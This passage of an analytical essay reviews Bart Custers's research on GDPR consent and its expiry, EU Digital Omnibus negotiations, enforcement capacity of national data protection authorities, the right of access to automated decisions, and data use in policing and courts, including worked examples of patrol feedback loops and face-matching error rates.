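Renewals would also add to the requests that people already ignore. Custers listed the excess of requests among the problems of consent, and he presented expiry dates only as a tool that may be useful in some situations and as a starting point for discussion. He could have made a stronger reply, because under his proposal the processing of people's data stops if they ignore a request for renewal. This works well for a forgotten dating account but badly for a service that people use every day, which can require a click before letting them in.

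Consent already expires under Australia's Consumer Data Right, a scheme that lets customers share data held by companies such as banks. The Data Standards Body's *Amending business consumer disclosure consent* (2025) advises companies to remind business customers several times that their consent is about to end, but not so often that the reminders cause fatigue.

### EU proposals on repeated requests

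The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would limit how often companies may ask for consent. People could refuse with a single click, and the company could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. The proposal would also restrict new requests while an earlier consent is still valid. The law firm Osborne Clarke suggests in its commentary, *Digital Regulation*, that it may be safest for companies to put explicit expiry dates on consent, so that they know when they may ask again. Companies might then voluntarily adopt the expiry dates that Custers wanted the law to require, although they could choose periods much longer than two or three years.

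The Commission also wanted browsers to pass on users' choices automatically, so that users would not have to answer every website separately. According to PPC Land, a compromise text in the Council kept the six-month rule but dropped the browser signal. The privacy organisation noyb blamed the removal on lobbying by the tracking industry. Custers and colleagues recount that an earlier proposal for an ePrivacy Regulation would have made browser settings binding on websites, but a 2020 draft similarly dropped that requirement.

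On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that includes no duty for browsers, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position also keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The European Parliament was not expected to settle its own position until February 2027, so none of these changes is law yet.

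### Why consent survives

Custers and his five co-authors also considered in their 2022 chapter why consent remains so common despite its failures. One reason is that it suits companies, which can easily prove that a customer clicked "accept". If a company relies on its legitimate interests, another legal ground under the GDPR, it has to weigh them against the customer's interests, and a regulator may disagree with the result. Regulators generally do not accept this ground for intrusive tracking and profiling for advertising, so advertisers have to rely on consent for these.

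Relying on consent also leaves customers to judge the risks, often when dealing with a much more powerful company. Consumer law prohibits some unfair practices even if the customer agrees to them. But Custers and colleagues argue that data protection law largely ignores such differences in power as long as the company can argue that the customer consented freely.

Parental consent does not remove these problems. The GDPR lets countries set the age at which children can consent to online services themselves, from 13 to 16. Below that age a parent must agree, but the parent may not understand the processing any better than the child does. A teenager exploring their sexual identity may also not want a parent to know which websites they use.

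Researchers in biomedicine and genetics have developed a more flexible form, dynamic consent, in which participants and researchers stay in contact. A patient who gave a blood sample for a diabetes study could later refuse its use in a study of alcoholism, or change an earlier choice. Researchers ask again when the purpose changes, whereas consent with an expiry date comes up for renewal after a fixed time. This makes it harder for an organisation to gradually extend its use of the data, but participants can face another request for each new use.

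Participants could limit the number of requests by setting rules in advance, such as accepting studies on certain subjects by researchers with a good reputation. But they would then again be agreeing to studies that nobody has described yet. Software could also learn people's preferences and answer for them, though Custers and his co-authors warn that consent may then lose its moral force.

The best argument for keeping consent is that people value different things. One person may gladly accept tracking in return for free music while another would rather pay, and a regulator cannot know which choice is right for each. The other legal grounds allow an organisation to process data without asking what the person wants, although people can object in some cases. The 2022 chapter discusses making consent only one factor in a general test of legitimate interests, or regulating the design of services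 directly, but warns that such reforms could lead to paternalism and less innovation. In 2013 Custers and colleagues also concluded that informational self-determination had many virtues and that the law should not abandon it.

This supports a right to refuse more than it supports the current stream of consent requests. Consent is most meaningful when requests are rare, the consequences are clear and people lose little by refusing, as in a well-run medical study. Everyday advertising and profiling usually don't meet those conditions, so limits that apply regardless of what people click would protect them better.

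The Council's position of October 2026 would reduce the role of consent in another way. According to Cornelißen, it would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for developing and operating AI systems. Many companies already train AI on this basis, but its legality has been disputed. People would receive fewer requests for consent, but companies would be the first to judge whose interests matter more.

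## Enforcing data protection, and data in policing and criminal courts, 2015 to 2026

Companies that decide for themselves whose interests matter more need outside checks. In the EU, these come mainly from national data protection authorities, which can investigate and fine organisations. Custers has often found enforcement too mild. The publication list in Leiden University's *Bart Custers* includes a 2007 newspaper article on how softly the Netherlands treats companies that violate privacy, and a 2019 column whose title says that the privacy watchdog has money and now needs teeth. Between those years, he edited a study of how data protection authorities worked in practice.

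### One directive, eight countries

*De bescherming van persoonsgegevens* (Custers, Dechesne and colleagues, 2017) compared the protection of personal data in the Netherlands with that in Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Romania and Italy. The study followed a motion the Dutch parliament passed in November 2014, according to a letter to parliament from the Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2017). Custers, Sears and colleagues published parts of the study in English in *EU Personal Data Protection in Policy and Practice* (2019).

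All eight countries still had laws based on the 1995 directive, which left many standards open. The researchers chose both strict and lenient countries, with different legal systems and from different parts of Europe. They collected documents and existing surveys, worked through a long questionnaire for each country, and asked experts and the authorities to fill the gaps. They then sorted the material under 23 headings, from media attention to the use of powers.

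The laws turned out to be much alike, but the authorities were not. These figures date from 2014 to 2017:

| Country | Staff | Budget (€ million) | Maximum fine by the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 442 | 26.5 | €580,000 |
| Italy | 121 | 19.2 | €300,000 |
| France | 192 | 19.0 | €3 million |
| Germany (federal authority only) | 110 | 13.7 | €300,000 |
| Netherlands | 73 | 8.1 | €820,000 or 10% of turnover |
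| Ireland | 60 | 7.5 | €100,000 |
| Sweden | 40 | 4.6 | €105,000 |
| Romania | 41 | 0.7 | €22,000 or 2% of turnover |

Germany would be far ahead if the table included the authorities of its 16 states. Of the others, Ireland spent the most relative to its economy and had doubled its authority's budget in two years. But this comparison makes Ireland look better than it should, because Facebook has its European headquarters there, so the Irish authority supervises a company with users all over Europe.

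Custers and colleagues concluded that Germany led in most respects, Italy and Romania were at the bottom, and the Netherlands was above average. The Dutch data protection authority was well known to the public, but it hardly talked to the individual organisations it supervised and did not process citizens' complaints.

The ranking is better evidence of effort than of results. The researchers found little comparable information on how authorities used their powers, because countries count complaints and questions differently and an investigation can take a few days or several years. They did find that the Italian authority collected €3.5 million in fines in one year, while the Romanian authority collected €250,000. Neither the ranking nor the fines show whether companies in Germany broke the law less often than companies in Italy.

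The GDPR has since removed the largest differences in powers. Authorities must handle complaints and can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a result, Sweden's fixed maximum rose about 190-fold. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main establishment usually takes the lead, which has made the Irish authority's capacity a concern for the whole EU.

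Organisations throughout the EU must now report serious data breaches. Custers and colleagues had praised the Netherlands and Germany for introducing this duty early, but in a 2020 newspaper article Custers gave three reasons why it did not work.

Resources still differ greatly between countries. SGI's *Effective Data Protection*, a set of country ratings, calls the French authority's staff of 225 in 2020 modest, though this was up from 192 in 2016. The Dutch authority has taken on more work. Tilburg University and Berenschot's *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2025) found that its mission had shifted from protecting personal data to protecting citizens in the digital world, although its field was already large. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) devoted a report, *GDPR in practice* (2024), to the challenges that data protection authorities face.

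### What people can find out

People can also enforce some of their rights themselves, starting with the right of access. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, they can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of those decisions.

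Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, examined what this means in practice. They surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 countries, the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and 21 replied. They asked the authorities which types of information organisations generally provide and which types the authorities considered essential. Many skipped the first question. Custers and Heijne also interviewed experts from seven privacy organisations.

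| Type of information | Authorities saying organisations provide it | Authorities calling it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 12 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| Data obtained from others | 7 of 11 | 13 of 16 |
| Inferred data | 8 of 12 | 13 of 16 |
| Categories or profiles assigned to the person | 7 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| Description of how the algorithm works | 3 of 10 | 11 of 16 |
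| Login details for direct access | 6 of 10 | 7 of 16 |
| Computer code | 0 of 10 | 1 of 16 |

The description of the algorithm, which comes closest to what the law explicitly demands, is the weakest point. Information about consequences was also scarce. Only one of eight authorities said that organisations list the pros and cons of the processing for the person, and only two said that organisations quantify its significance.

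Custers and Heijne conclude that organisations rarely or never provide most of these types of information. This conclusion fits the answers about consequences better than it fits the table, in which a majority reported that people do receive inferred data and profiles. The answers are also the impressions of a dozen regulators, who mainly hear about requests when something goes wrong. A count of what organisations sent to people who asked would be stronger evidence.

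Few people seem to complain about automated decisions. Among the authorities that kept statistics, only those of Malta and Spain mentioned such complaints, one each. In the Spanish case, a man who had been refused a credit card asked for his data and got an incomplete answer, which the authority ordered the bank to complete. Cost can be another barrier to getting access to data. In 2020 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €830,000 for an organisation that charged people relatively high fees for it.

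Organisations often invoke trade secrets or intellectual property in their defence. Ten of the 21 authorities had seen this in complaints about access. A bank may have good reason to hide its scoring method from competitors, but the GDPR's preamble says such interests should not lead it to refuse all information.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed this conflict in February 2025. An Austrian identified as CK had asked the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her. The company refused, citing an Austrian law that denied access to such information where it would compromise a trade secret (Covington, *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets*, 2025). The Court held that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used a person's data to reach its result, and that a country may not automatically deny access to protect trade secrets. If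 a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the company's interests against the person's.

The ruling brings the law close to what most authorities in the survey had wanted. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, reads it as establishing a right to have a specific automated decision explained, and asks what role remains for Article 86 of the AI Act, which contains a similar right. According to Warthon (2024), in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, governments may also restrict access to prevent people from manipulating a system or to spare officials an excessive burden, provided the restriction is proportionate.

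### Correcting a prediction

Access is most useful if people can act on what they find. Suppose a life insurer wrongly predicts that an applicant smokes. Custers and Vrabec conclude that the applicant can have this prediction erased, unlike a profile, but cannot have it corrected to "non-smoker". The right to take data to another company probably does not cover predictions either.

Their reading of the right to correction is open to question, because the GDPR grants it for "inaccurate personal data" with no condition on who produced the data. Proving that a prediction is inaccurate is a harder problem, since a recorded 70% chance of smoking may be correct for the applicant's group even if the applicant has never smoked.

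Custers and Vrabec think a broader reading of the rights may fit the aims of the GDPR better, since people already know their own address and learn little from seeing it again. But it would cause more conflicts with trade secrets and with other people's privacy. Some American states, including California and Colorado, explicitly count inferences as personal information.

### Data in police work

When the police process data to investigate crimes, a 2016 EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. In 2019 Custers and M. R. Leiser wrote that flaws in the directive's design were causing practical problems. Custers and Vergouw had already published a survey in 2015 of the technologies that police forces found promising, the obstacles to using them and what the police needed. A 2022 chapter gives an overview of AI in substantive criminal law, which defines offences, and in procedural law, which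 governs investigations and trials.

*The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) gives examples of how far automated enforcement has come. In many countries, a speed camera can lead to a printed fine with almost no human involvement. Chatbots can talk to people online to find out whether they have broken a rule. But licence plate recognition systems often generate more alerts than the police can handle, so officers switch them off.

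More data can also mislead the police. Custers has described a force that watches minority neighbourhoods and so fills its database with suspects from minorities. If the force then uses the database to decide where to patrol, the data appear to justify its earlier choices. He returned to such "positive feedback loops" in a 2018 chapter on profiling.

An invented example shows when the loop gets worse. Districts A and B have the same population and the same amount of crime. In the first year the police send 60% of their patrols to A. Each patrol records the same number of offences, so A also has 60% of the recorded crime.

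If the police divide the next year's patrols in proportion to these records, A again gets 60%, and the error persists without growing. If they instead concentrate on the apparent hot spot, dividing patrols in proportion to the square of the records, A's share rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, in the second year and 84% in the third. An offender in A is then five times as likely to enter the database as one in B, up from one and a half times in the first year.

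Deleting ethnicity from the database would not help if most members of a minority live in A, because the district would serve as a proxy for ethnicity. Deleting old records would not help either, since each year's patrols produce the same distortion again. Adding information that does not come from patrols does help. If half of all records came from victims' reports, spread equally over the districts, A's share of recorded crime in the first year would be 55%. If patrols were allocated in proportion to recorded crime, that share would fall to 52.5% in the second year and approach 50% after that. The correction may be weaker in practice, because victims who distrust the police report fewer crimes.

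The example assumes that the areas have equal crime. If A had more, sending more patrols there could be reasonable, but the police could not learn this from records that depend on where they patrol. In a 2016 newspaper article, Custers opposed selection by ethnicity itself, arguing that ethnic profiling was illegal and should stay so. Writing more widely about data in government, he warned in 2019 that the fight against fraud must not end in "Kafka" and complained in 2021 that the Dutch government was too fixated on data.

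### What judges need to understand

If errors like these come before a court, the judge has to recognise them. In *A fair trial in complex technology cases* (2024), Custers argues that judges need a basic understanding of complex technologies. A 2023 Dutch version presents this knowledge as a requirement of a fair trial.

Another invented example shows why. The police compare a face on a security video with a database of a million people, using software that wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. The prosecutor tells the court that the software is 99.99% accurate, but a search of the whole database will produce about 100 false matches. Even if the offender is in the database and the software finds them, a match alone gives only about a 1% chance that the defendant is the right person. To see this, a judge has to ask how many people the police searched, but doesn't have to know how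 the software compares faces.

A modest training requirement for judges, like the one Custers proposes, is reasonable even though courts can appoint experts, who may know far more than a judge could learn in a course. A judge still has to notice that a case needs an expert, ask the right questions and choose between experts who disagree. But training will not help much if the police or a supplier keep the error rate secret, so judges also need the power to obtain such information.

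### A right to break the law?

Custers also thinks better technology could make enforcement too good. In his 2023 article, he writes that this can happen through surveillance, which detects violations so that somebody can punish them, or through "technoregulation", which makes violations impossible by design, as when software stops a drone from flying near an airport.

As a result, Custers expects people to have fewer opportunities to challenge rules, judges to have less discretion, and enforcement to become less proportionate. A speed camera records a speeding driver whether or not his wife is in labour. Jaywalking on an empty street at night harms nobody. Few people could obey every rule all the time, and in 2020 the Dutch authorities recorded 7.8 million traffic offences.

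In his main argument, Custers compares law with evolution. Species need genetic variation to adapt, and he thinks legal systems similarly need some deviation from the rules, because it can reveal that a rule has become unfair. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and some later repealed them. He suggests that if machines had punished every blasphemous remark, legislators might have missed the signal that the rule was outdated.

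Custers thinks officers and judges should decide when to leave a rule unenforced. They would normally have to apply it, and to explain any decision not to. He opposes giving citizens a right to break the law, which he considers a contradiction in terms.

The argument applies more strongly to technoregulation than to surveillance. Protesters who break an unjust law often want the police to arrest them, because a trial draws attention to the law and lets a court review it. Perfect surveillance would still let them break the law and face the consequences, but perfect prevention would not. Custers also relies on the limits of technology, which in 2023 he considered far from able to do the work of judges. That part of his case will be weaker if software can one day recognise good excuses. Another difficulty, which Guenther raises in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, is that rules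 for the responsible use of AI will themselves come to depend on AI.

A serious reply to Custers is that uneven enforcement also discriminates. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* presents the argument that perfect enforcement would stop officials from choosing a person and then looking for a crime. Frustration with bad laws could also push politicians to change them. In the invented example, 84% of patrols end up in district A, so its residents pay most of the fines for crossing the street on red, even though residents of district B do it too. Most of the freedom that Custers values therefore goes to residents of B.

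This undermines the comparison with evolution. Genetic mutations occur regardless of whom they help, but people decide where to send the police. If residents of B have more political influence, they have little reason to demand a better rule, because the existing one seldom affects them. Enforcing it everywhere might lead to reform sooner. One of Custers's own examples gives this some support. After traffic cameras made enforcement much stricter in Iowa, the state's Senate voted in 2018 to ban them, though it was not voting against the speed limits.

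Perfect enforcement would not end discrimination, because a rule can itself be unfair. A ban on sleeping in parks mainly affects homeless people, even if the police apply it to everyone. But the reply shows that a shortage of officers is a poor way to keep the law flexible. Custers lists both limited capacity and the discretion of officers and judges among the mechanisms that can be valuable, but only discretion involves a reason for sparing someone.

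His proposal that officers explain their exceptions comes closest to an answer. He adds that technology could register these exceptions and make decisions more consistent. An auditor could then discover that officers fine drivers in A but let them off with a warning in B. But the register would omit people whom no officer saw, and they account for most of the inequality in the example. The police would therefore also have to record where they send patrols and why, and compare their figures with a source such as a survey of victims.
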